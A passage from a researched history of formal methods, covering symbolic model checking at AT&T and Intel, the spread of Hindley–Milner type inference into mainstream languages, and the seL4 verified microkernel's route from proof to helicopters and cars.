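The remedy came from the ordered binary decision diagram (BDD), a data structure that Randal Bryant published in 1986. A BDD represents a yes-or-no function of many bits as a graph that branches on the bits in a fixed order, with identical parts merged. For example, a table showing whether the number of ones among 48 bits is odd would have 2⁴⁸ rows, about 280 trillion. A BDD for the same function only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even, so it needs one node for the first bit and two for each later bit, 95 in all.

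A set of states is also a yes-or-no function, which returns "yes" for the states in the set. The set of all states in which a certain bit is 0 needs only one node, even if it contains billions of states. In the autumn of 1987 Clarke's student Ken McMillan realized that a model checker could store both the marked states and the possible steps between states as BDDs. It could then mark a huge set of states in one operation. The time and memory needed for this approach, called symbolic model checking, depend on the size of the diagrams and not directly on the number of states. In 1990 McMillan, Clarke and their colleagues reported checking systems with more than 10²⁰ states, about as many as 67 registers allow. Checking that many states at EMC's speed would have taken over 30 billion years. Later refinements raised the number of states to 10¹²⁰.

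These records depend on regular structure in the circuit. For some functions, every BDD is enormous. Multiplication is the most important of these in practice. In a small experiment that Bryant reports in Grumberg and Veith's collection, a BDD program given 15 minutes could prove that (x + y) + z always equals x + (y + z) for 32-bit numbers, the largest size he tried. It could prove the same law for multiplication only up to 8 bits. Even for other circuits, BDD-based checkers could usually handle only hundreds of state variables, according to a 1999 paper reproduced in Biere and Kröning's *SAT Based Model Checking*. That paper introduced bounded model checking, which searches for counterexamples up to a fixed length without BDDs.

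### Bell Labs and the first chips

Telephone companies were searching the states of their protocols before anyone combined the search with temporal logic. Gerard Holzmann's program Pan found an error in AT&T's switching software in November 1980. At AT&T's Bell Labs, the mathematician Robert Kurshan was developing a checker called COSPAN, which used automata instead of temporal logic for specifications. He admits he did not know the relevant literature at the time. In 1983 he applied an early version to a hand-made model of AT&T's implementation of a data-network protocol. The checker reported two real bugs and about a dozen failures caused only by his simplifications in the model.

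Kurshan's first chip was a packet controller with about 200,000 transistors. AT&T's marketing department had rejected the project because it was expected to take 30 staff-years, and the disgruntled project manager invited Kurshan to try his method on it unofficially. Between 1987 and 1989, Kurshan and three of the manager's staff completed the design in six staff-years and checked more than 200 properties. The chip passed its system test easily but ran at half the expected speed, partly because they had simplified the design to make it easier to verify. This is Kurshan's own account of his success, and the 30 staff-years were only a forecast.

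Kurshan expected many requests, but none came. The same development group declined to use the method again because it could not rely on research software that nobody was paid to maintain. The department that supported AT&T's design tools said it would consider taking on COSPAN once 20 development teams had asked for it. He calculated that at two years per project, this would take him 40 years.

In 1990 four Intel designers attended a course that Kurshan gave in Israel and asked him to check a protocol for the P5, later sold as the Pentium. The protocol kept data in the processor's cache, a small fast memory, consistent with the main memory. Intel had simulated it for 13 months with billions of test inputs. Kurshan built a model from the designers' sketches, and for ten days they explained why each error he reported was a mistake in his model. The error he found in version 19 of the model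 was a real bug in the P5. Intel offered $250,000 for COSPAN, AT&T asked for ten times as much, and the talks collapsed after a year. But they led AT&T's management to have the tool supported internally, and in 1998 a commercial version, FormalCheck, went on general sale and earned $4.5 million in nine months.

McMillan's symbolic model checker, SMV, spread more easily because Carnegie Mellon University gave it away. In 1992 Clarke's group used it to check the cache protocol of Futurebus+, a bus standard in development since 1988, and found several errors. This was the first time an automatic verification tool had found errors in a standard from the IEEE, a professional body for engineers.

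At Fujitsu, a communications chip with 111,000 logic gates began to duplicate and lose data a few seconds after power-up. Masahiro Fujita describes the case in a piece accompanying Clarke and Kurshan's article. Reproducing the fault in simulation would have taken hundreds of millions of cycles. An engineer checked the main components separately, found no errors, and then built a simplified model of how they were connected. SMV found the fault in less than half an hour, though it took more than 50 clock cycles to appear.

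### The Pentium bug

In 1994 users learned that the Pentium gave wrong answers to some floating-point divisions. The division circuit used a table of values, and Intel explained that a faulty script had omitted a few of them when it produced the hardware version. Some put the cost to Intel at $500 million. Clarke and Kurshan pointed out that a proof about the division algorithm would not have prevented the error unless it also covered the script or its output.

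Intel was already interested in model checking before the bug, having tried to buy COSPAN three years earlier. But the bug gave it a strong reason to verify arithmetic, which Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), two Intel engineers, describe as a focus of formal verification there ever since. BDDs were weakest at arithmetic, because of multiplication, so Intel adopted model checking for control logic, which decides what happens when, and a mixture of symbolic simulation and theorem proving for arithmetic.

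Limor Fix, who worked on Intel's tools, describes the model-checking side in Grumberg and Veith's collection. From 1995 to 1999, two leading processor teams used Prover, which combined an improved version of SMV with a temporal language designed for hardware. They found important bugs with it, some of which might otherwise have reached silicon. But engineers had to divide designs into small blocks and write down assumptions about each block's neighbours. Good properties were hard to write, nobody could tell whether there were enough of them, and the team might have to rewrite them whenever the design changed.

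According to *High Level Formal Verification of Next-Generation Microprocessors* (Schubert, 2003), the Pentium 4, launched in 2000, was the first Intel processor line to use formal property verification on a wide scale. The work produced about 14,000 specifications and found 18 critical bugs before the first chips were made, including a rounding error in multiplication and a possible deadlock. But Intel's model checker could handle only hundreds of inputs and state elements at a time, and proving one property of the memory unit took about three person-years. The need for verification was also growing, since Intel's engineers had found about 800 logic bugs in the Pentium before manufacture and 7,855 in the Pentium 4.

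Fix credits two changes with making the method widespread inside Intel. Designers could now write properties as assertions directly in the code describing the circuit, using a new language called ForSpec. Ordinary simulation also checked every assertion automatically, so an assertion was useful even if the model checker could not prove it.

Outside Intel, one obstacle was that each tool had its own property language. A company that wanted to compare two tools had to write all its properties twice. IBM's language, Sugar, was based on CTL, while ForSpec was based on the version of temporal logic without A and E. Intel (2001) announced that it had submitted ForSpec to Accellera, an industry standards body, and that three makers of design tools would adopt it. In 2005 the IEEE issued a common standard, the Property Specification Language (PSL), which included major parts of ForSpec.

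### Replacing tests on the Core i7

Before the Core i7, Intel had mostly used formal verification in addition to normal testing. For that chip, it relied on formal verification as the main check on the execution cluster, the part of each core that carries out calculations. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes the project. The cluster implements more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small steps that a processor breaks a program's instructions into. A single operation on two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. Simulation of the full chip ran at two or three clock cycles per second, so all the simulation done before manufacture covered only a few minutes of a real chip's running time.

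The team still simulated the cluster early on to find simple errors, but it dropped coverage-driven testing, which is normally the main part of the work. In coverage-driven testing, engineers list the interesting situations and generate random inputs until they have hit nearly all of them. The verification took about twenty person-years, with five to eight people working at a time, about the size of an ordinary testing team or slightly larger.

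The main technique was symbolic simulation, which runs a circuit on variables instead of zeros and ones. If the inputs of an AND gate are a and b, its output is the formula a ∧ b, so one run covers all four combinations. The tool simulates as many clock cycles as an instruction needs, then compares the resulting formulas with the specification. Intel's version, symbolic trajectory evaluation, also allows the value "unknown" for signals that do not matter, which keeps the formulas small. Engineers still had to split multiplication and division into stages.

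Symbolic simulation covers only a fixed number of clock cycles, unlike model checking, which covers runs of any length. For control logic, the team therefore added invariants that hold after the chip starts up and that every clock cycle preserves. The main invariant had about 800 parts, which people had to work out. The method did not use model checking in the 1981 sense, a search through all reachable states. However, both approaches use BDDs, and Schubert classes symbolic trajectory evaluation as a kind of model checking.

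Kaivola and colleagues say that the project found a variety of errors, but they give a number only for the ones it missed. Three bugs reached silicon, the fewest of any cluster in the design, and full-chip tests caught two more before manufacture. In three of the five cases the formal specification was wrong or incomplete, and in the other two the team had not yet verified the relevant logic. The comparison with other clusters is rough, since some parts of a processor are harder to get right than others.

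The team also explains why formal verification had seemed a poor investment when added to full testing. Testing finds most of the bugs and gets most of the credit, and the few that remain are so obscure that only a thorough and expensive proof effort will find them. Formal verification is a better investment if it replaces the tests.

### Eight years to a chip, about twenty to routine use

The first industrial use of model checking was on AT&T's packet controller, which was completed in 1989, eight years after Clarke and Emerson's 1981 paper. Kurshan had written the checker himself, but he worked independently of the inventors of model checking, and the chip belonged to a product group. A stricter definition of industrial use might require a company's own engineers to use a checker based on temporal logic. Intel's engineers did so in 1995, 14 years after the 1981 paper. Counting from Pnueli's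 1977 paper adds four years to each figure.

Model checking took 19 years to reach routine use if the Pentium 4 marks that point, and 24 years if the 2005 standard does. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) supports a date near the start of this range. It describes comprehensive formal verification of execution clusters as standard practice in nearly all Intel Core projects for two decades, though that work is based on symbolic simulation. Abstract interpretation took 34 to 43 years to become routine, and 24 to 29 years to produce a proof about a complete industrial program.

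Model checking reached its first products quickly because chip design suited it unusually well. A digital circuit has finitely many states, and engineers already described circuits in languages precise enough for tools to translate into hardware. Clarke and colleagues note that a tool can generate an exact model from such a description, but that for software, someone must first define what the programming language means.

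Model checking was also useful long before it could verify a whole chip. Kurshan found that designers showed little interest when he told them their design was correct, since they already believed it, but took notice when he showed them a bug. They could replay a counterexample in their own simulator without trusting the checker or understanding how it worked. Engineers got nothing comparable from the Cousots' theory until researchers had dealt with its false alarms.

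The 11 to 16 years between the first chip and routine use had less to do with the algorithms. Kurshan wrote that the technology was always well ahead of its adoption, and that the obstacles were procedural. Designers had to explain in detail what each block should do, test teams had to learn a new way of working, and managers had to risk a schedule on an unfamiliar tool. In his account, chip makers accepted all this only when their usual testing had become more expensive than changing.

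## How did Hindley–Milner type inference reach mainstream languages?

A type describes the kind of data an expression produces, and therefore what a program may do with it. `int` is the type of whole numbers, `bool` is the type of truth values, and `int → bool` is the type of functions that take a whole number and return a truth value. A type checker, usually part of the compiler, rejects programs that would make errors such as adding a number to a truth value. Many languages require the programmer to write the type of every variable. With type inference, the compiler works out the types from the code.

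Some functions work on data of many types. A function that reverses a list takes the same steps whatever the list contains, so it has the type `a list → a list`, where the type variable `a` stands for any type. A type like this is called polymorphic, and replacing `a` with `int` gives one of its instances, `int list → int list`.

Hindley–Milner inference finds polymorphic types for programs without type annotations. The logician Roger Hindley published the central result in 1969, and the computer scientist Robin Milner rediscovered it and built it into a programming language in the 1970s. Related features reached Java, C#, C++, Swift and Rust between 2004 and 2018, but they vary widely in how much of the original idea they contain.

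### Inferring a type

In the language OCaml, `fun f x -> f (f x)` is a function that takes `f` and `x` and applies `f` to `x` twice. The compiler can find its type as follows:

1. It gives each parameter an unknown type: `f` has type t₁ and `x` has type t₂.
2. The inner call, `f x`, has some result type t₃. Since `f` takes `x` and returns this result, t₁ = t₂ → t₃.
3. The outer call applies `f` to that result and returns something of type t₄, so t₁ = t₃ → t₄.
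4. Together the equations give t₂ → t₃ = t₃ → t₄. Two function types are equal only if their arguments match and their results match, so t₂ = t₃ and t₃ = t₄.
5. Only one unknown remains, which the compiler names `a`. Then `f` has type `a → a`, `x` has type `a`, and the whole function has type `(a → a) → a → a`.

Solving such equations is called unification. In 1965, John Alan Robinson published a general algorithm that finds the most general solution or reports that none exists. If a programmer passes `not`, which has type `bool → bool`, to this function, then `a` becomes `bool`. If they pass `length`, which takes a list and returns a number, `a` would have to be both a list and a number, so the equations have no solution and the compiler reports a type error.

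Milner's own contribution concerned local definitions. In `let id = fun x -> x in (id 1, id true)`, the compiler first infers the type `a → a` for `id`. It then generalizes this type, so that each use of `id` gets its own copy of `a`, one for `int` and one for `bool`. It may not generalize a type variable that also appears in the type of an enclosing function's parameter. MacQueen, Harper and Reppy, in *The History of Standard ML*, illustrate the restriction with two functions, which look like this in OCaml:

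- `fun x -> let f = fun y -> (y, x) in (f 2, f true)`
- `fun x -> let f = fun y -> y :: x in (f 2, f true)`

The compiler accepts the first, which only pairs `y` with `x`. In the second, `f` puts `y` at the front of the list `x`, so `y` must have the same type as the elements of `x`. The compiler rejects the second because `x` cannot be both a list of numbers and a list of truth values.

Milner (1978) proved in *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming* that a program with correctly assigned types cannot "go wrong", meaning it never applies an operation to data of the wrong type. This is soundness in the same sense as for Astrée, but the specification is much weaker, so a well-typed program can still divide by zero or give the wrong answer. Type checkers also raise false alarms. The program `(fun id -> (id 1, id true)) (fun x -> x)` would run without error, but the compiler rejects it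 because `id` is a parameter here, and a parameter has only one type inside its function.

*Principal type-schemes for functional programs* (Damas and Milner, 1982) proved that Milner's algorithm, called W, always finds the most general type, which Milner had not shown. If the typing rules allow an expression any type, W returns a principal type, of which every other permitted type is an instance. For the function that applies `f` twice, every correct type is an instance of `(a → a) → a → a`. If the rules allow no type, W fails, so a compiler can always decide whether a program is well typed. The proof covers only the part of the language without side effects such as assignment.

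### From logic to ML

Hindley was working on combinatory logic, a theory of functions without variables. In *The Principal Type-Scheme of an Object in Combinatory Logic* (1969), he proved that every typable expression has a principal type and used Robinson's algorithm to find it. Haskell Curry proved the result independently at almost the same time. According to MacQueen and colleagues, Max Newman had already published an algorithm for inferring types in 1943.

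Milner knew nothing of this work when he began building a proof assistant called LCF in Edinburgh in 1973. Users wrote programs that constructed proofs, and he wanted to ensure that no bug in these programs could produce a false theorem. He therefore designed a language, ML (for "meta language"), in which only valid proof steps could create a value of type "theorem". An ordinary type system would have enforced this, but without the flexibility he was used to in Lisp, which checks types only while a program runs. Polymorphic inference let him enforce the rule and keep that flexibility.

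By the time Milner published the theory, the type checker had been in use for nearly two years and caught a significant proportion of programming errors. In the early 1980s Luca Cardelli, a graduate student, wrote a compiler that let people use ML outside the proof assistant. Work on a common standard began soon afterwards and led to the published definition of Standard ML in 1990. Not everyone joined the effort, and in the blog post *Memories*, Paulson (2022) describes the split that produced the French dialect Caml as "deeply unfortunate". Caml's successor OCaml appeared in 1996. Haskell, whose first report came out in 1990, also started from Hindley–Milner inference.

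ML's early industrial users mostly wrote tools that analyse or transform other programs. In 1994 two researchers at AT&T's Bell Labs described pdiff, a tool written in Standard ML that helped engineers write safe database transactions for the 5ESS telephone switch. Abstract Hardware Limited built hardware verification tools in Standard ML before 1999. In 1999 a commercial product called AnnoDomini used the language to repair year-2000 bugs in COBOL programs.

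### Why full inference did not spread unchanged

Assignment caused trouble inside ML itself. Consider this OCaml program:

`let r = ref [] in r := [1]; not (List.hd !r)`

The program creates a storage cell `r` containing an empty list, stores the list `[1]` in it, then reads back the first element and applies logical negation to it. An empty list can have any element type. If the compiler generalizes the type of `r`, it can treat the cell as holding numbers when the program writes to it and truth values when the program reads from it, so the program applies logical negation to the number 1. The LCF version of ML had what MacQueen and colleagues call "rather obscure and ad hoc" rules to prevent this, and Standard ML at first used a special kind of type variable.

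In 1995 Andrew Wright proposed a simpler rule, the value restriction. The compiler generalizes a definition only if its right-hand side is already a value, such as a function, and needs no computation. Creating a cell is a computation, so `r` gets one element type, and the program fails to compile. Wright checked more than 200,000 lines of Standard ML and found that the rule required only 31 rewrites of one simple kind and a few other small edits. The revised definition of Standard ML adopted the rule in 1997, 19 years after Milner's paper.

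Overloading, the use of one symbol for several operations, poses a different difficulty. In `fun x -> x + x`, the plus sign might add whole numbers or real numbers. The types `int → int` and `real → real` are both correct, but `a → a` is too general, since truth values cannot be added. Milner left overloading aside. The 1990 version of Standard ML could not give this function a type, and the 1997 version assumes whole numbers. OCaml uses a separate symbol, `+.`, for floating-point addition. Haskell uses type classes, which Philip Wadler and Stephen Blott described in 1989, to give the function a type that covers any type with addition.

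The greatest obstacle in object-oriented languages was subtyping. If `Int` is a subtype of `Real`, code that expects a `Real` also accepts an `Int`, so the type checker has to solve inequalities instead of equations. Suppose `f` in the earlier example has type `p → q`. The second call takes the result of the first, so `q` must be a subtype of `p`, but the two need not be equal. A rounding function of type `Real → Int` meets this condition, and applying it twice turns a `Real` into an `Int`. No instance of `(a → a) → a → a` captures this behavior. If `a` is `Real`, the type no longer shows that the result is a whole number, and if `a` is `Int`, the resulting function cannot take 2.5.

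The most general type is now (p → q) → p → q with the condition that q is a subtype of p. Such conditions accumulate as functions call one another, and the inferred types become long and hard to read. Hindley noticed a form of this problem in 1969, when he remarked that if axioms made one type a subset of another, even the identity function would have no principal type.

Error messages were another drawback. A compiler that solves equations across a long stretch of code reports an error where two pieces of information conflict, which may be far from the mistake. MacQueen and colleagues count more than forty publications, including four doctoral theses, on improving these messages. They think the problem mainly affects beginners, who learn to trace the flow of types, though a mainstream language has many beginners.

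### Generics in Java and C#

Polymorphic types are useful even if the programmer has to write them down. Before 2004, a Java list could hold objects of any kind, and the compiler did not track which. A programmer who took a string out of a list had to add a cast, an instruction to treat the object as a string, and the program failed at run time if the object was something else. With generics, the programmer declares a `List<String>`, and the compiler checks that only strings go in.

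In *Making the future safe for the past* (October 1998), Bracha, Odersky and colleagues presented GJ, a design that added generics to Java without changing the machine that runs Java programs. The GJ compiler checks the types, then erases the type parameters and inserts the casts that programmers used to write by hand. Wadler, one of the four designers, had also worked on Haskell. He wrote in the programming magazine *Dr. Dobb's* that GJ's generics resembled polymorphism in ML and Haskell, but also generics in Ada and templates in C++.

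All four GJ designers helped write the draft specification for generics in Java itself, *Adding Generics to the Java Programming Language* (Bracha, Cohen and colleagues, 2003), which promised full compatibility with existing code. Java 5 introduced generics in 2004, but compatibility weakened the guarantee. A program may pass a `List<String>` to old code, written without generics, that puts a number in it. The compiler only warns about this, and one of the casts it inserted may fail later.

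C# followed in 2005, with a more direct connection to ML. Andrew Kennedy had helped write a Standard ML compiler for the Java virtual machine. MacQueen and colleagues report that his experience carried over directly to .NET, Microsoft's platform for C#.

### Local inference

Java's generics made written types longer, which made omitting them more attractive. Pierce and Turner's *Local Type Inference*, a 1998 conference paper that was later expanded, gave up on inferring every type. They wanted a compiler to supply the annotations that are "both common and silly", and measured about 160,000 lines of ML to identify them. On average, programmers used a polymorphic function at a particular type once every three lines. They defined local variables about once every 12 lines, but in all but one of the programs they defined local functions only once every 66 lines. Pierce and Turner concluded that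 a language could reasonably require annotations on function definitions, where they also serve as documentation, if it inferred most of the rest.

Their compiler infers types only from neighbouring parts of the program. When the identity function is applied to 3, both `Int` and `Real` would be correct choices for its type parameter, and the compiler chooses `Int` because it gives the most precise result type. The compiler also passes information inwards, so if a function expects an argument of type `Int → Int`, a programmer can pass it `fun x -> x` without annotating `x`. But it cannot work out a type for `fun x -> x + 1` if the function stands alone in a definition, although ML can do this easily.

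*Local Contextual Type Inference* (Xue, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that local type inference is now the main technique in Java, C#, TypeScript, Flow and Scala. The technique's theory has lagged behind its use. Xue and colleagues believe their computer-checked proofs, published 28 years after the first paper on local type inference, are the first for any algorithm of this kind.

The most visible and simplest form of type inference in mainstream languages lets programmers omit the type of a local variable. In Java, `var names = new ArrayList<String>()` gives `names` the type of the expression on the right. C# introduced `var` in 2007, and C++ introduced the equivalent `auto` in 2011. *JEP 286* (Goetz, 2016) proposed the feature for Java to reduce the "ceremony" of writing code, and it arrived in March 2018. The compiler doesn't need unification for this, because it already had to work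 out the type of the right-hand side to check it against the declared type.

### F#, Swift and Rust

F# is one of three newer languages that kept more of the original method. Microsoft included it in its Visual Studio development environment in 2010. F# is a close relative of OCaml and infers polymorphic types for whole functions, but it also has to work with .NET objects, which have subtypes and overloaded methods. The F# compiler processes a program from left to right and must determine an object's type before it can look up one of its methods, so programmers sometimes have to add a type annotation.

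Rust, which reached version 1.0 in 2015, requires written types on every named function but uses unification inside the body. A programmer can create an empty list with `let mut v = Vec::new()` and add a byte to it several lines later, and the compiler infers from that addition that `v` is a list of bytes. Java's `var` infers a type only from the initial value, so it cannot do this. Rust does not generalize local definitions as Milner did, so an unnamed function stored in a variable has only one type. Rust handles overloading with traits, which derive from Haskell's type classes, and has almost no subtyping.

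Apple released Swift in 2014 as its new language for iPhone and Mac software. Swift also requires types on function definitions, and its compiler collects type constraints and solves them within small pieces of code, usually one statement at a time. Swift allows both overloading and subtyping, so the compiler may have to try many combinations, and their number can grow exponentially with the length of an expression. The compiler sometimes stops with an error message suggesting that the programmer split the expression.

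### Adoption without a decision

Most programmers who use these features never set out to use a formal method. They installed a new version of Java, or learned Swift to write iPhone apps, and the compiler checked their types with each build. Only the language designers needed to understand unification or principal types.

The specification notation Z spread very differently at IBM, according to *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2020). From the early 1980s to 1993, Oxford researchers helped IBM's laboratory at Hursley use Z on CICS, a large transaction-processing system. Engineers needed a course to write Z, others needed one just to read it, and the work depended on enthusiasts inside the company. The collaboration won a Queen's Award in 1992. When several of the people involved met in 2011, they found little trace of Z at Hursley. Some of its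 supporters had moved to other jobs, and less sympathetic managers were choosing the methods.

### Which date counts as adoption?

The table gives the years since Hindley's paper and since Milner's. All the dates except pdiff's are release dates. Programmers took some time to switch, so the lags to routine use are slightly longer.

| Step | Year | Years from 1969 | Years from 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
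| pdiff, for AT&T's 5ESS switch | 1994 | 25 | 16 |
| Generics in Java | 2004 | 35 | 26 |
| Generics in C# | 2005 | 36 | 27 |
| `var` in C# | 2007 | 38 | 29 |
| F# in Visual Studio | 2010 | 41 | 32 |
| `auto` in C++ | 2011 | 42 | 33 |
| Swift | 2014 | 45 | 36 |
| Rust 1.0 | 2015 | 46 | 37 |
| `var` in Java | 2018 | 49 | 40 |

Hindley–Milner type inference took at most 25 years to reach its first industrial use. It took between 26 and 49 years to reach routine use, depending on which paper marks the start and how much of the idea a language must keep to count.

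Generics give the shortest lags, but they are a doubtful measure of how long type inference took to reach mainstream languages. They brought polymorphic types to millions of programmers, who still had to write most of them out. Generics also have other origins. Christopher Strachey described parametric polymorphism in 1967, two years before Hindley's paper, and Damas and Milner were already comparing their types with Ada's generics in 1982. Java might well have got generics even without Hindley–Milner inference.

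The case for counting `var` and `auto` is even weaker. They save keystrokes and look like ML, but a compiler could have offered them without any of the theory. Counting from Hindley to Java's `var` gives the longest lag in the table, although `var` draws least on his work.

A stricter standard would require the full result, with principal types for whole programs and no annotations. Only ML and its close relatives come near that, and none of them is a routine choice across the software industry, so the lag would still be growing after 57 years. Some firms do use them routinely, including the trading company Jane Street, whose main language has been OCaml since the 2000s. If Jane Street counts as a large firm at that time, the lag would be about 40 years or less.

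The fairest date for Hindley–Milner's arrival in the mainstream is probably 2014, when Swift brought inference by constraint solving to a very large group of ordinary programmers. Swift and Rust dropped inference across function boundaries, but their compilers still treat missing types as unknowns and solve for them, which Hindley and Milner made possible. The lag is 45 years from Hindley's paper, or 36 years from Milner's, which was the first to apply the method to a working programming language.

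## How did the seL4 kernel get from proof to products?

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, with full control of the hardware. It divides memory and processor time among the other programs and keeps them from interfering with each other. Nothing protects those programs from an error in the kernel, so a single kernel bug can crash the machine or let an attacker take it over. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts mainstream operating systems at tens of millions of lines of code. A microkernel contains only the code that must run in privileged mode, typically tens of thousands of lines, and leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs.

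seL4 is a microkernel of roughly 10,000 lines that Gernot Heiser, Gerwin Klein and their colleagues developed in Sydney. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, they completed the proof that its C code behaves as its specification requires on 29 July 2009. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked every step. Type inference gives a weak guarantee about every program in a language, whereas the seL4 proof gives a very strong guarantee about one program, which many products can then use. A car with seL4 went into mass production 15 years later.

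### The 2009 proof

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification defines what each operation does. An executable specification, which a tool generated from a prototype written in Haskell, adds the algorithms and data structures. The third description is the C code. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the executable specification *refines* the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

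Refinement means that the more detailed description allows no behavior that the less detailed one forbids. Suppose the abstract specification lets the kernel switch to any program that is ready to run, and the C code takes the first program in a queue. The proof must then show that the queue contains only programs that are ready. In general, whenever the C code can move from state s to state s′, and s corresponds to an abstract state σ, the abstract specification must allow a step from σ to some state σ′ that corresponds to s′. If this holds for every step, it holds for runs of any length. An engineer can then prove a property of the form {P} S {Q} (if P is true before S runs, Q is true afterwards) about the abstract specification, which is about a third the size of the C code, and the property will also hold for the C code.

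Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants. One group makes it safe to reuse memory. seL4 controls access with capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each refer to one object and list what the holder may do with it. The kernel must not reuse a block of memory while anything in the system still refers to an object there. Searching the whole memory would take too long, so the C code only checks whether the block's capability has any descendants in a tree that records which capability came from which. The proof shows that if there are none, nothing in the block is in use, because every object in use has at least one capability that points to it, and every capability that points into the block is a descendant of the block's own capability.

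As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, loops forever or follows a null pointer, whatever the programs running on it do. In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. The proof also didn't cover 1,200 lines of C that run only at startup.

The team found 160 bugs in the C code, 144 of them during the proof. Many were typing mistakes or misreadings of the specification. For example, the code compared a value from the interrupt controller with zero, although the controller reports "no interrupt" as 255. Student projects and work on an Intel version had already uncovered the other 16 bugs. Nobody had tested the C code systematically by then, so these numbers don't show how many bugs thorough testing would have found.

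### Eleven person-years or twenty-five?

Heiser gives the effort for the first proof as 11 person-years, for 8,500 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof. Other accounts give anything from 20 to 25 person-years because they include other work. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, break the total down as follows:

| Work | Person-years |
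|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Reusable frameworks, libraries and proof tools | 9 |
| Formal specifications of seL4 | 0.5 |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 |
| Total | 22.7 |

Heiser's figure of 11 person-years covers the two refinement proofs. The total rises to 20.5 person-years with the specifications and reusable tools, and to 22.7 with the kernel. *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that made seL4, gives about 25 person-years for the whole project, including documentation.

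Heiser's 200,000 lines include the reusable tools but his 11 person-years do not, so the two figures are not quite comparable. The refinement proofs alone come to about 165,000 lines. They cover 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, all but the start-up code, so there are about 22 lines of proof for each line of C.

Klein and colleagues calculated a cost of $362 per line of code, or about $3.1 million in total. They estimated that a similar kernel would now take eight person-years, including the proof, which is twice the standard estimate for writing such a kernel without one. They argued that the proof was cheaper than conventional certification at a high security level. The 2009 paper used a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for such certification, but the 2014 paper used $1,000. Even at the lower figure, certifying seL4 would cost $8.7 million, although that total rests on a rule of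 thumb, while the $3.1 million is a measured cost.

### Integrity, confidentiality and compiled code

A kernel that meets its specification could still be insecure if the specification allowed programs to interfere with each other. The team therefore proved further properties of the abstract specification, which carry over to the C code. The first was integrity, meaning that a program can change only the data its capabilities allow it to change. For example, if program A may only send messages to program B, A can affect B's message buffer and whether B is waiting, but nothing else outside A. This proof took 0.6 person-years.

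Confidentiality means that one program cannot learn anything about another without permission. Proving this took 3.4 person-years, partly because the abstract specification left some choices open. If the kernel may pick any of several options, its choice could depend on another program's secrets and so reveal them. The team spent about half the time removing these open choices, and finished the proof in November 2012. The proof does not cover timing channels, through which a program learns something from how long an operation takes.

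A third project removed the need to trust the compiler. Its tools compared the compiled kernel with the C code and proved that both behave the same way. This took two person-years, and the team published the result in 2013. The kernel still depended on correct hardware, assembly code and start-up code.

### The Unmanned Little Bird

seL4's best-documented trial was part of HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes it. In 2013 professional penetration testers attacked the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. They gained enough control to crash it or to send it wherever they liked.

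The helicopter has a flight computer, which flies it, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground station and runs the camera. The mission computer's software was a single large application on Linux. Boeing's engineers, who were not experts in formal methods, did most of the rebuilding. First they put the whole system in a virtual machine on top of seL4, which added no security by itself. Then they split it into parts that could communicate only through a few narrow channels. They rewrote the ground-station link, the encryption and the mission manager in a language that rules out many kinds of crash. The camera software stayed on Linux because rewriting it was not worth the effort, but it ran in its own virtual machine because everyone expected it to have vulnerabilities.

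In February 2017 the rebuilt helicopter took off from Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board. The attackers had all the source code and documentation, access to all external communications, and full administrator rights on the camera's virtual machine, as if they had already broken into it. During the flight they attacked the mission computer with rogue camera software and with a virus from a USB stick inserted during maintenance. They compromised some subsystems but could not affect the safe operation of the aircraft, and the pilot never touched the controls.

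The test was hard, since the attackers started inside the system and knew how it worked. But it mainly tested isolation between components, which seL4 is designed to provide, and seL4's makers wrote the account of the test. Nobody had proved the whole system secure. The network component was ordinary C code, and the argument connecting the kernel's proofs to the helicopter's safety was informal.

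### Secure devices, a drone contest and a car

The team released seL4 and its proofs as open source in July 2014, five years after the first proof. DornerWorks, an American engineering firm, has used the kernel in work for customers since 2015, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025). *seL4 in Australia* (2020) reports that a secure communication device based on seL4 had received approval for defence use with information classified up to secret. A second device, which connects military networks of different classifications, was still under evaluation.

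In August 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to "steal this drone". The drone ran on seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody managed to compromise it. This is weaker evidence than the helicopter test, because the result depended on who took part and how long they had. Heiser also reports that seL4 was in use in national-security systems by March 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has worked with seL4 since 2016 and has helped to build several products on it, although the public descriptions give few details.

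The first mass-market product came from the Chinese car maker NIO. *seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles* (Qu, 2024) dates the start of the project to 2021–22, when two or three people built a prototype. The team grew to about 40 and produced SkyOS-M, an operating system on top of seL4 that handles vehicle body control. It went into mass production in September 2024 in the ONVO L60, an electric car from a NIO sub-brand, and NIO has since added it to other models.

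Qu also reports that more than 600,000 NIO vehicles were on the road with SkyOS by October 2024, but nearly all of them must have lacked seL4. SkyOS is a family of systems, and *OS for Software Defined Vehicle* (Wang, 2023) shows that only SkyOS-M and the hypervisor SkyOS-H, which runs virtual machines, are built on seL4. The cars NIO had shipped since 2022 used other SkyOS systems, and the L60 had been in production for only about a month. Neither Qu nor Heiser says how many cars run seL4.

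### What slowed uptake

Heiser blames the slow uptake mainly on how hard the kernel is to use. seL4 has no file system, no networking and no device drivers, and he calls it "the assembly language of OSes". Even a system with just one process calling another needs about 50 kernel objects, which the developer has to create and connect. The mission computer in the drone programme needed tens of thousands of objects and capabilities. The HACMS partners had tools that generated most of this set-up from a diagram of components, but someone still had to write the drivers and services.

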